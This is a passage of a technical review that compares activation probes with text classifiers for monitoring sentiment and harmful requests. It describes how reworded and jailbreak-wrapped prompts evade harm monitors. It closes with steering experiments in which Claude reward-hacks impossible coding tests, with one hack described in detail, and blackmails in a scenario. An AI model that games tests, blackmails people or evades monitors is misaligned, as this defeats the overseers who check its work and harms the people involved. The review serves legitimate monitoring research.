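
A model may respond to a negation internally and still give the wrong answer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), which does not concern sentiment, found that models were much less accurate on negated prompts, although a more sensitive measure showed that they were reacting to the negation. A graded sentiment score might therefore move in the right direction without changing the label. A probe could detect this shift, but so could a text classifier that compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" instead of taking the written answer.

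The most direct evidence for probes comes from GPT-2. Tigges and colleagues found a sentiment direction in the model, and the readings for negated words along that direction changed sign after a few layers. None of these studies ran a probe and a text classifier on the same negated sentences.

### Sarcasm and unstated emotion

Sarcasm uses positive words to mean the opposite. As part of their work on a system that controls a robot's face, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Emo-H2A* whether activations reflect this reversal. They built 200 sets of three texts, each a sentence of context followed by a quotation. One text might read "It rained all week. 'Lovely weather,' she said." The second would put the same quotation after a week of sunshine, and the third would keep the rain but replace the quotation with a literal complaint.

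The valence score runs from −1 to 1. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, it was 0.19 lower on average for the sarcastic version than for the sincere one, even though the quotations were identical. At the positive keyword itself ("lovely" in the example), the drop was 0.22. The sarcastic and literally negative versions scored within 0.15 of each other in 81.5% of the sets. Llama-3.2-3B gave similar results, with drops of 0.20 and 0.16.

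These results show that context changes the activation at a positive word, but the bad news in the first sentence could lower the score even if the model doesn't recognise sarcasm. Examples with bad news followed by a sincerely cheerful quotation would separate the two explanations. The researchers also did not test a text classifier, which could use the same context.

Shroff (2026), in *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax*, applied a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on tweets to 867 sarcastic and 2,601 other tweets. The model's average confidence was 0.741 on the sarcastic tweets and 0.770 on the others. The difference is statistically clear but far too small to identify individual sarcastic tweets, since the standard deviation within each group was about 0.17. The test could not measure accuracy because the tweets had no sentiment labels.

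Other texts convey an emotion through the situation without naming it. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) points out that the usual datasets for studying emotion in language models contain explicit emotional words, which makes it hard to tell whether a probe detects the emotion or the vocabulary. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) used 96 short emotional scenes without such words and 96 neutral scenes on the same topics. One of the emotional scenes describes grief through a table set for two, an untouched plate and an urn.

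Probes separated emotional scenes that did not name the emotion from neutral scenes with an AUROC of 1.000 in all six Llama and Gemma models. They were worse at telling eight emotions apart in these scenes than in texts that named the emotion. AUROC was 4.6% to 6.7% lower in the 1-billion-parameter models and 1.1% to 1.9% lower in the models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. A keyword-based sentiment classifier detected almost nothing in the same scenes.

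This is good evidence that probes detect more than emotional words. But one psychologist wrote all the scenes, and a perfect score on 192 texts may partly reflect how clearly the two groups differ. The keyword list is also a very weak baseline, and sentence embeddings might have classified the urn scene correctly too.

### Paraphrases of whole reviews

Shroff also had two small language models paraphrase 5,000 Yelp reviews, with instructions to keep the sentiment. The RoBERTa classifier's accuracy rose from 82.2% on the originals to 88.0% on one model's paraphrases and 86.0% on the other's. VADER's accuracy rose from 70.1% to 73.4% on the first set but fell to 68.4% on the second. Shroff suggests that the paraphrases removed unusual phrasing that was not in the tweets used to train RoBERTa.

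Higher accuracy after paraphrasing does not mean that the classifier was robust. Depending on the classifier and the paraphrasing model, 11.5% to 17.7% of reviews received a different label after paraphrasing. For RoBERTa and the better set of paraphrases, 573 labels changed and the number of correct ones rose by 291, so up to 141 reviews may have gone from correctly to wrongly classified. An operator who looked only at accuracy would miss these errors. Nobody checked the paraphrases by hand, so some may have changed the sentiment of the review.

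A prompted model can also fail to return a usable label. In *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025), which used texts from a low-resource setting, Llama 3 8B labelled as few as 37.6% of a set of texts rewritten to reverse their sentiment, while the strongest GPT-4 models labelled all of them. A probe or a fine-tuned classifier always returns a score, although the score may be wrong.

### Probes that learn trigger words

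No comparable study has tested sentiment probes on large numbers of rewritten texts. Researchers have done more of this testing on harmful requests, where rewording is a common way to get past a safety system. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes that used the last token's activation in the last layer. They were over 98% accurate on data like their training data, but detected between 0% and 43% of the requests in two new collections of harmful requests. For example, a probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was 99.4% accurate on data like its training data but detected 0.4% of one new collection.

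To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request but keep its form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless requests, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly, so they had apparently learned the typical form of a harmful request. They also reacted to individual trigger words and wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

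The training data may explain much of this. The probes were trained on harmful requests from one source and ordinary instructions from another, so any difference in style between the sources helped separate the two kinds of text. McKenzie and colleagues removed giveaway words and varied the style of their training texts, and their probes for high-stakes conversations transferred much better.

Wang and colleagues also trained a Naive Bayes classifier, which uses only the frequencies of words and short phrases. It was 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data, which shows that the task required little understanding. They did not report its performance on the new collections, so their study doesn't show whether a text classifier would have been more robust.

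### Fifteen models and 2,248 reworded prompts

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) is the largest direct comparison to address that question, again for harmful requests. It tested 15 open chat models with up to 32 billion parameters and compared 38 activation readers, each a combination of a scoring method, a training set and a token position. The readers included linear probes, small neural networks and Latent Guard, a published monitor that checks whether a prompt's activations are closer to the average for harmful or harmless prompts.

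Half of the probes used the last token of the user's instruction, the first point at which the model has processed the whole request, and the other half used the last token before the reply. The text classifiers were TF-IDF with logistic regression, two classifiers on sentence embeddings, and Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter guard model. All except Llama Guard could learn from the same labelled prompts as the probes.

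The test prompts are existing requests, reworded so that their surface suggests the wrong answer:

| Rewording | Correct label | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Slang, dialect, misspellings and similar changes | Harmful | 662 |
| A legitimate-sounding argument for the request | Harmful | 750 |
| Jailbreak wrapping, meant to get around safety training | Harmful | 300 |
| Jailbreak wrapping | Harmless | 300 |
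| One or two alarming words | Harmless | 236 |

On familiar data, every activation monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.998. The embedding classifiers scored 0.98 to 0.99, TF-IDF 0.96 to 0.98 and Llama Guard 1.000. The next table gives the results on the reworded prompts, using activations from the end of the instruction and 2,000 training examples per class. Llama Guard had no extra training.

| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
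|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Linear probe | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Small neural network on activations | 0.809 | 36.0% |
| TF-IDF | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Logistic regression on embeddings | 0.794 | 32.7% |
| Small neural network on embeddings | 0.811 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.811 | 39.5% |
| The chat model's own refusals | – | 32.1% |

For the last column, Mishra and colleagues also treated each chat model's refusals as a monitor. They set every other monitor's threshold so that it flagged the same share of harmless prompts as the model refused, typically 4.5%.

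The figures are medians over the 15 models, so the difference between two of them does not give the typical difference within a model. In paired comparisons, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.060 higher than TF-IDF's, and clearly higher in 14 models. It was 0.015 higher than that of logistic regression on embeddings, and clearly higher in only three models. The two small neural networks performed almost equally. With 500 examples per class, the best activation reader scored 0.77 and the embedding classifier 0.80.

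Activations at the end of the instruction contained little usable information about harm that sentence embeddings lacked. Near-perfect scores on familiar data did not predict how far each monitor's score would fall on unfamiliar data. TF-IDF also beat Latent Guard in every model, a poor result for a monitor meant to use the model's internal representation of a request.

The strongest monitor in the study was another text classifier, Jev, which returns the probability that a prompt fits a written definition of harm. It caught 66.8% of the harmful prompts and had an AUROC of 0.90, while no activation monitor exceeded 0.84. Jev's developer has not published its size or training data, and each prompt requires a paid call to an outside service.

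### Persuasive framing

The probes had one clear advantage over the embedding classifiers, on harmful requests wrapped in a persuasive argument. One such prompt presented a request about creating fake invoices as a way to help prevent fraud. On these prompts, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of logistic regression on embeddings, and the difference was clear in all 15 models.

A sentence embedding summarises the whole text, so a long, respectable argument may obscure the request inside it. The chat model has to identify the request to answer it, so its activations may keep the request more distinct from the argument. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test why the activations had an advantage.

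The advantage also required 2,000 labelled prompts per class. With 100 per class, the linear probe's direction was almost the same as the difference of means (cosine similarity 0.975), but with 2,000 the similarity fell to 0.32. The larger set gave the probe enough information to put less weight on features that often accompany harmful requests but don't make them harmful. Latent Guard always uses class averages, and it remained weak on persuasive prompts even with more data.

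Even with this advantage, activation readers at the end of the instruction detected at most 26% of the persuasive requests at the matched false-positive rate. The chat models themselves refused only 4.7%.

Llama Guard, by contrast, still ranked the persuasively reworded prompts almost as well as the plain versions, but it flagged only 11% of the requests it had flagged in plain form. The rewording had lowered most of their scores below the threshold. An operator could catch some of these requests by lowering the threshold, but would also get more false alarms. A sentiment monitor could similarly miss a furious customer who writes in formal, courteous language.

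The probes also seemed better at handling harmless prompts with alarming words. When the researchers set the threshold using only these prompts, the probes trained on 2,000 examples per class caught far more harmful requests than the embedding classifier did. But at that threshold, the linear probe at the end of the instruction also flagged 59% of the harmless prompts with jailbreak wrapping, while the models themselves refused 4%.

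### A judgment of the request or a plan to refuse

Latent Guard did much better when applied just before the reply than at the end of the instruction. Just before the reply, it caught 43.9% of the harmful prompts, a paired gain of 7.4 percentage points over the models' own refusals. It was clearly better than the refusals in 12 models and clearly worse in none. At the end of the instruction, with the same training examples, it was worse than the refusals in 13 models.

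The problem is that the last activation before the reply also determines how the reply begins. A monitor that reads it may be detecting that the model is about to refuse. Mishra and colleagues describe a harm score as a mixture:

score = a × judgment + b × plan + noise

The monitor's score can reflect both the model's judgment of a request and its tendency to refuse it. If the score depends heavily on the tendency to refuse, a persuasive argument that makes the model willing to help will also lower the score. The monitor will then miss the cases where an independent check would be most useful.

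Models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so accuracy can't separate the two parts. The researchers therefore looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. Suppose model A refuses the first two prompts below and answers the others, while model B does the opposite.

| Prompt | Refused by | Shared score | A's own score | B's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
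| 2 | A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If both models produce the shared score, it depends only on the prompt. It ranks A's refusals above A's answers in three of four pairs, for an AUROC of 0.75. For B, the refused and answered prompts are reversed, so the AUROC has to be 0.25. The researchers' disagreement statistic is

Π = AUROC for A + AUROC for B − 1

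which gives 0.75 + 0.25 − 1 = 0. If each model has its own score, as in the last two columns, the AUROC is 1 for A and 0.75 for B, and Π is 0.75. A positive value means that the scores follow each model's own decisions.

For Latent Guard on the reworded prompts, Π was 0.05 at the end of the instruction and 0.42 just before the reply. The probability that the reply would begin with a typical refusal word had a Π of 0.49. On a separate set of 1,048 prompts, Latent Guard's values at these two points were 0.04 and 0.23. The test can't rule out a plan that all the models share, but it shows that the later score depends much more on the individual model's decision than the earlier one does.

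The same pattern held for all 38 readers. Those with a Π of 0.18 or less gained at most 3 percentage points over the models' refusals, while those with a Π of 0.25 or more gained 4 to 10 points. No reader had a Π between 0.18 and 0.25. Across the layers before the reply, both the gain and the link to the decision appeared about 40% to 50% of the way through the model.

The linear probe's gain over the refusals fell with more training data, from 8.2 points with 100 examples per class to 3.2 with 500 and −2.5 with 2,000, as its scores became less tied to the model's decision. This also suggests that the probes just before the reply were not detecting harm, because more examples labelled by harm should have improved probes that were.

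One harmless prompt, which asked for synonyms of "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay, shows the difference. Llama-3-8B answered it, and Latent Guard flagged it only at the end of the instruction, apparently because of the word "murder". Gemma-3-12B refused it, and there Latent Guard flagged it only at the point just before the reply, making the same mistake as the model.

Part of the monitor's gain before the reply came from how the researchers counted refusals. They searched replies for standard refusal phrases, so they counted "There is no credible scientific evidence" as an answer to a request for insulting statistics. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that the phrase search had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Some of the monitor's apparent extra catches were therefore requests that the model had refused in nonstandard wording, though the monitor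 also caught a few that the model fully answered.

Sentiment monitors could have a similar problem. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion activations at the colon before Claude's reply predict the reply's tone, so a probe for customers' anger at that token might partly measure how apologetic the chatbot is about to be. An operator could adapt the disagreement test by running two chatbots on the same complaints and checking whether the anger scores differ where only one apologises.

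### Adversarial pressure

*Activation Monitoring*, an earlier paper by Patel and Wang, reports that activation monitors withstand adversarial pressure better than text classifiers, whatever access the attacker has. The newer study's results are less favourable to probes: rewording a request was often enough to defeat one, and good text classifiers did about as well as probes or better, except on persuasive prompts.

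The two findings do not directly contradict each other, because Patel and Wang studied harmful outputs, while Mishra and colleagues studied requests and left out attacks designed to manipulate activations. Mishra and colleagues also tested only single-token readers. Probes that combine many tokens may be more robust, such as the attention and window designs that worked best for McKenzie and colleagues and for Kramár and colleagues. An attacker who optimises against either kind of monitor can weaken it.

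For sentiment, a bank would have to run its own comparison. It could usefully follow Du and colleagues, whose events each have two outcomes, with each outcome written in eight styles. Comparing styles within one outcome tests whether tone changes the score, and comparing outcomes within one style tests whether the score follows the sentiment. The bank should leave some styles out of training and count how many individual labels change as well as how many are correct.

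## Testing whether the model uses the direction a probe reads

Suppose the bank's probe gives angry messages high scores, however customers word them, and the chatbot answers these messages with apologies. We would need separate evidence for three claims to conclude that the chatbot apologises because of whatever the probe detects.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Sentiment can be decoded from the activations | The probe is accurate on new texts, and much less accurate when trained on random labels |
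| Changing the direction changes the output | Adding or removing the direction shifts the output more than equally large changes in random directions |
| The model relies on the direction in ordinary use | Removing the direction and little else makes normal answers worse, and restoring the information repairs them |

A probe's accuracy is evidence only that sentiment can be decoded from the model's activations. Steering can support the claim that changing activations along the probe's direction changes the output, but it may push them to values that no ordinary text produces. If the output then changes, that doesn't show that the model depends on the direction without steering.

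### Control tasks

A probe with many weights can do well by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much memorising contributes. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

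A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Selectivity can also change the choice of layer. Linear probes on ELMo's second layer were 0.6 points less accurate than those on the first, but 5.4 points more selective.

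Sentiment usually belongs to a whole text, so random labels for single words are a poor fit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts random-label controls to probes that predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help it answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes' AUROC was on average 0.26 to 0.28 higher than that of the control probes.

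The bank could shuffle its sentiment labels among messages about the same product and train a control probe on the shuffled labels. The control could still learn that messages about mortgages are usually complaints, but nothing more about sentiment. The margin by which the real probe outperforms the control would show how much the real probe detects besides the product.

### Removing information and watching the output

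Control tasks test only what a probe can decode, not whether the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT uses a property by removing information about it from BERT's last layer and measuring how well BERT could still predict words. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, removed the directions it used, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until the classifier did no better than always guessing the most common label.

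A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word started a phrase, compared with 59% for guessing the most common label. Yet removing this information slightly raised BERT's word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing broad part-of-speech categories, such as noun and verb, reduced it from 94.1% to 61.9%. Across the six properties tested, the probe's accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much removal reduced BERT's accuracy.

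Whether a model uses the information a probe reads can also depend on the layer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the activations at the objects affected the answer, although probes could barely decode the count from them. In the last layers, probes could decode the count easily, but changing those activations no longer affected the answer. A layer where probes work well can also affect the model's answers. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes for emotion were most accurate around layer 10, and *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a clear drop in the model's own accuracy when the researchers disabled attention in that layer.

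Elazar and colleagues used two controls. They removed the same number of random directions, to check whether any removal of that size would do as much harm. They also gave BERT the correct labels for the removed property and retrained the part of the model after the point of removal. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property can account for the damage.

The random control exposed a weakness in the method. To remove grammatical relations such as subject and object, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and almost any deletion that large severely damages the model's performance. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the experiment with two methods that alter BERT's representations less. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each removal,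 compared with 94.1% before. The figures in brackets show accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

| Property removed | Repeated removal | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

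With repeated removal, removing random directions did more damage than removing the chosen ones in two of the three cases, so those drops are not evidence that BERT uses the property. With the gentler methods, removing random directions did almost nothing and removing the chosen ones still did harm, though far less than in the original experiment. For grammatical relations, the drop was 7 to 15 points instead of 87.

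### Erasing a concept with the smallest change

LEACE stands for least-squares concept erasure. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. It then gives the linear edit that achieves this with the smallest average squared change:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − m)

Here m is the average activation, W rescales the activations so they vary equally in all directions, P keeps only the part correlated with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two classes, such as positive and negative, the edit removes one direction in the rescaled space.

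The four texts from the earlier logistic regression example show the effect. Each text's first number depends on sentiment, and its second depends mostly on something irrelevant.

| Text | Before | After LEACE | After removing (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | (2, 5) | (1.5, 4.5) | (0.5, 3.5) |
| Negative | (2, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) | (2.5, 1.5) |
| Positive | (1, 4) | (1.5, 4.5) | (0.5, 3.5) |
| Positive | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) | (2.5, 1.5) |

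Both edits make the negative texts indistinguishable from the positive ones. LEACE moves each activation by a squared distance of 0.5. Setting each activation's component along the difference of means, (1, 1), to the average moves it by a squared distance of 2.5 on average. The larger edit destroys more of the irrelevant number, which the model may use for something else.

When the researchers erased part-of-speech information from every layer of a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Random erasure left the loss at 0.69. An older, cruder method raised it to 3.24, which would have overstated the model's reliance on parts of speech.

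LEACE also does not guarantee complete erasure. The model's later layers are nonlinear and might recover information that a linear classifier can't. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also points out that equal class averages do not guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose four negative texts have projections of 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four positive texts all have projections of 0. Both averages are 0, but the negative text has the higher projection in three quarters of the negative-positive pairs.

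### Matching the size of the change

For a single direction d of length 1, ablation and steering change an activation h as follows:

h(ablated) = h − β(h · d)d

h(steered) = h ± η‖h‖d

β is the fraction of the component to remove, from 0 to 1. ‖h‖ is the length of h, so η = 0.05 makes the change 5% as long as the activation.

In the toy model, the activation at "good" in "The film was not good" was (1.0, 2.0, 1.5), the direction for negative sentiment was (0.6, 0, 0.8), and the projection was 1.8. Full ablation subtracts 1.8 times the direction:

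(1.0, 2.0, 1.5) − 1.8 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (−0.08, 2.0, 0.06)

The new projection is 0, and the probe's score falls from 0.80 to σ(−0.4) ≈ 0.40. The edit removes 45% of the activation's squared length (1.8² = 3.24 of 7.25).

The activation's projection onto a random direction, (0.96, 0, −0.28), is only 0.54, so ablating that direction removes 0.54² = 0.29 from the activation's squared length, or 4%. If the model's answer changes more after the sentiment ablation, that may be because it removed eleven times as much squared length. To make the comparison fair, one can match the sizes of the two edits by removing only 0.54/1.8, or 30%, of the sentiment component. But this leaves most of the sentiment in place. The projection falls from 1.8 to 1.26, and the probe still gives a score of 0.70.

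A direction computed from real texts usually accounts for much more of an activation's squared length than a random direction does. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, a random direction accounts for 1/2,048 of the squared length on average.

Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, computed a valence direction from short stories about nine emotional categories and removed it from three Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy on SST-2 fell by 5.5 to 37.2 points, compared with at most 0.9 points when random directions were removed. The random vectors had the same length as the valence vector, but Radwan did not match how much each one removed from the activations. The accuracy figures come from a classifier trained on the unaltered activations, not from the model's own answers. Removing a direction that this classifier depends on will lower its accuracy whether or not the language model uses that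 direction.

### Steering the two Qwen models

Khan and colleagues measured how steering changes the model's own output. To get a valence direction, they averaged the vectors for joy, love, excitement and gratitude and subtracted the average for sadness, anger, fear and disgust. For comparison, they computed a sentiment direction from texts labelled positive or negative, and drew 50 random directions. They steered with each direction at every token of the text, in one layer, and measured the margin between the log-probabilities of "positive" and "negative". The table gives half the difference between the margin after adding the direction and the margin after subtracting it, with the direction scaled to 5% of the activation's length.

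| Direction | SST-2, 0.5B | SST-2, 3B | TweetEval, 0.5B | TweetEval, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Valence, denoised | 0.80 | 1.21 | 0.39 | 1.21 |
| Sentiment | 1.19 | 2.33 | 0.40 | 1.31 |
| Random, median | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Random, largest | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.59 |

A response of 1.2 multiplies the odds of "positive" over "negative" by about 3.3. The denoised valence direction beat all 50 random directions in every setting, and did so at the two lower strengths the researchers tried as well. A direction with no special effect would beat all 50 about once in 51 tries. Without denoising, the valence direction beat the median random direction but never the best one. The undenoised direction was almost at right angles to the sentiment direction, with cosine similarities of 0.04 to 0.23. Denoising raised them to between 0.55 and 0.72.

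Radwan, by contrast, found that steering along a valence direction changed the sentiment of generated text in Llama and Mistral models but not in Qwen or Gemma models. The studies used different directions and measured different outputs. A direction might affect how Qwen labels a text without affecting the tone of its writing.

### Removing the emotion subspace

Khan and colleagues then removed all eight emotion directions at once. The original vectors add up to zero, so they span only seven dimensions, and each control removed a random seven-dimensional subspace. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, on 600 texts per test. The two SST-2 tests used different samples.

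| Removal | SST-2, 0.5B | SST-2, 3B | TweetEval, 0.5B | TweetEval, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole emotion subspace | 1.5 | 4.2 | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| Emotion subspace, denoised | 0.8 | 0.3 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| Excess over random, size matched | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Excess over random, denoised, size matched | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

On TweetEval, removing a random subspace lowered the score by only 0.8 points in the smaller model and 0.5 in the larger one. But random removal was also a smaller edit. It took away 0.8% and 0.35% of the activations' squared length, while removing the emotion subspace took away 4.7% and 8.1%, about 6 and 23 times as much.

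Khan and colleagues scaled down the emotion removal separately for each text to match the size of the random removal. Judging by the average sizes, they removed roughly 40% of the emotion component in the smaller model and 20% in the larger one, so the excess losses of 2.4 and 1.1 points are effects of a partial removal. These losses show that changes within the emotion subspace do more harm than random changes of the same size, but not that the other seven or eight points of the full loss came merely from the size of the edit. One could test that by enlarging the random removal instead. Removing about 42 random dimensions from the smaller model, or 166 from the larger one, would take away as much as the full emotion removal did.

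Khan and colleagues ran eight matched comparisons. With eight independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about a third, so they applied the Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard for the smallest p-values. Only the four TweetEval effects were significant after the correction, not the SST-2 effects. The evidence for the larger model's TweetEval effects is weak. Their corrected p-values are 0.042 and 0.048, and more conservative confidence intervals include zero. The researchers had looked at the TweetEval sample before the final analysis, and they call all these results exploratory.

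Part of the accuracy lost after full removal may come from a shifted cut-off. Full removal sets every text's projection to zero, whereas Tigges and colleagues set it to the dataset's average when they ablated Pythia. Setting it to zero could push all the margins towards one label without making positive and negative texts harder to tell apart. Khan and colleagues report accuracy after removal but not AUROC, which would separate the two effects.

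The experiment could also understate the model's reliance on the subspace. The researchers edited only the tokens of the text, and only in a single layer. Before that layer, attention may have copied some of the sentiment to the tokens that follow the text in the chat format, much as GPT-2 stored it at commas and full stops.

So changing the emotion directions affects these two models' answers. There is some evidence that the models ordinarily rely on these directions for tweets, but very little that they do for film reviews.

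### Emotion or sentiment

Even on tweets, the emotion subspace may matter only because it contains general sentiment. Between 41% and 67% of the sentiment direction's squared length lies inside that subspace, compared with less than 1% expected for a random seven-dimensional subspace.

One would expect this kind of overlap. Four of the eight emotions are positive and four are negative, so any space that separates them all will contain some direction that separates positive from negative. The V-shaped layout that Choi and Weber found in other models fits this. The labels also overlap, since people often express joy or gratitude in positive tweets.

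Removing the subspace therefore removes both general positivity and specific emotions, and the damage could come from losing either. To separate them, one could remove only the sentiment direction in one run, and only the part of the emotion subspace at right angles to it in another. If the second edit did no more harm than a random edit of the same size, the models would be using general positivity rather than specific emotions.

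Random directions are also a weak control, because activations hardly vary along most of them. In their work on tone and audience, Du and colleagues also used a stronger control, which was to erase subspaces computed from the same texts with shuffled labels. Erasing these had less effect than erasing the real tone and audience subspaces. Khan and colleagues suggest controls based on real data as future work.

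### When a monitor needs causal faithfulness

The bank doesn't need these tests to measure how its customers sound. If a probe is accurate and robust on customers' messages, it doesn't matter whether the chatbot uses the same information when it replies. A text classifier has no connection to the chatbot's computation, and this isn't considered a flaw. It even has an advantage in measuring the tone of replies, because it reads the text the customer receives, while a probe applied before the reply is written can only predict its tone.

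Causal faithfulness matters more when there is no text to check the score against, as when a monitor treats an active emotion concept as a warning about the model's next action. Anthropic's experiments in steering Claude towards desperation are relevant to such a monitor because they test whether the concept affects the model's behaviour, which held-out accuracy doesn't measure. Causal faithfulness also matters to anyone who wants to change the model's behaviour by editing the direction, or to explain a bad reply by pointing to the score.

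Signals that causally affect a model's output may also predict its behavior better on unfamiliar inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predicted whether models would correctly answer questions such as whether an item's price lay between two limits. They then changed details that should not matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. Their best method used parts of the activations already known to determine the answer, and under changes like these it improved average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. But researchers must first work out how the model solves the task, which they have not done for sentiment in real conversations.

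A single probe can combine information the model uses with information it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for true statements in Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer falsely. They split the activations into 16,384 learned features and ranked them by how much the probe's direction depended on them, then separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked highly in both changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random ones. Removing the probe-only features mainly changed the probe's reading. When the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap between shared and probe-only features was narrower, at 12.2%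 against 8.5%.

A probe that depends on such features can work well as long as the correlation lasts. One that partly detects refunds, for example, will look accurate until customers start to mention refunds cheerfully. Retraining the chatbot could also make the probe less accurate, because training adjusts a model according to its output and does little to preserve features that don't affect that output.

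That argument is plausible, but researchers have not tested it directly. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models for four safety-related properties, then kept the probes fixed while the models were updated. After fine-tuning, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. After quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, it fell that much in 1% to 3%. Probes that distinguish requests a model should refuse from harmless lookalikes were the most stable, with large drops in 8% of cases, compared with 57% for probes that detect personal information. This fits the idea that directions tied to behaviour last longer, but the refusal probes were also much more accurate to begin with.

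Retrained probes recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information had usually survived in a different direction. An update can also move directions that the model uses, so a successful ablation beforehand does not remove the need to test the probe again afterwards.

A closer link to the model's behaviour can also be a disadvantage. Monitors whose scores follow a model's decision to refuse tend to repeat its mistakes, as Mishra and colleagues found with harmful requests. A probe with a strong causal link to the chatbot's reply is the better choice for forecasting that reply, but a text classifier may be better for checking the chatbot independently.

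## When internal emotion signals and the written text disagree

A text classifier can check a chatbot independently, but only if the problem shows in the text. Much of the interest in probes comes from cases where it might not, such as when a model writes a composed reply while its activations indicate something like desperation. The best-known evidence for this comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew and colleagues computed emotion vectors from stories, steered the model with them, and counted how often it misbehaved. They say the vectors represent "functional emotions", which influence behaviour much as an emotion would in a person, but they don't claim that the model feels anything.

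### Impossible coding tasks

Reward hacking is passing a test by a trick that defeats its purpose. Sofroniew and colleagues used seven coding tasks with tests that no honest solution can pass. In one, Claude must write a function that sums 100,000 numbers in under 0.0001 seconds, and Python's built-in function takes about five times that long. But the test lists all contain evenly spaced numbers, so a formula (half the number of entries, times the sum of the first and last) gives the right total almost instantly. In one steered run, Claude's function checked the first ten entries for even spacing, then applied the formula to the whole list. It passed the tests, but it would return a wrong total for any list whose spacing changed after the tenth entry.

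The researchers varied the steering strength from −0.1 to +0.1, measured as a fraction of a typical activation's length. Increasing the strength along "desperate" over this range raised the rate of reward hacking across the seven tasks from about 5% to about 70%. The same increase along "calm" lowered it from about 65% to about 10%. The table shows the effect of steering at half the maximum strength on the list task and on a blackmail scenario described below.

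| Steering | Reward hacking on the list task | Blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 100% | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 100% | 66% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

The two kinds of steering that increased cheating had different effects on the writing. When the researchers steered away from "calm", Claude wrote in capitals, interrupted itself and asked outright whether it was supposed to cheat. When they steered towards "desperate", the reasoning in some transcripts was methodical and showed no clear signs of emotion. A sentiment classifier would probably have scored those transcripts as neutral.

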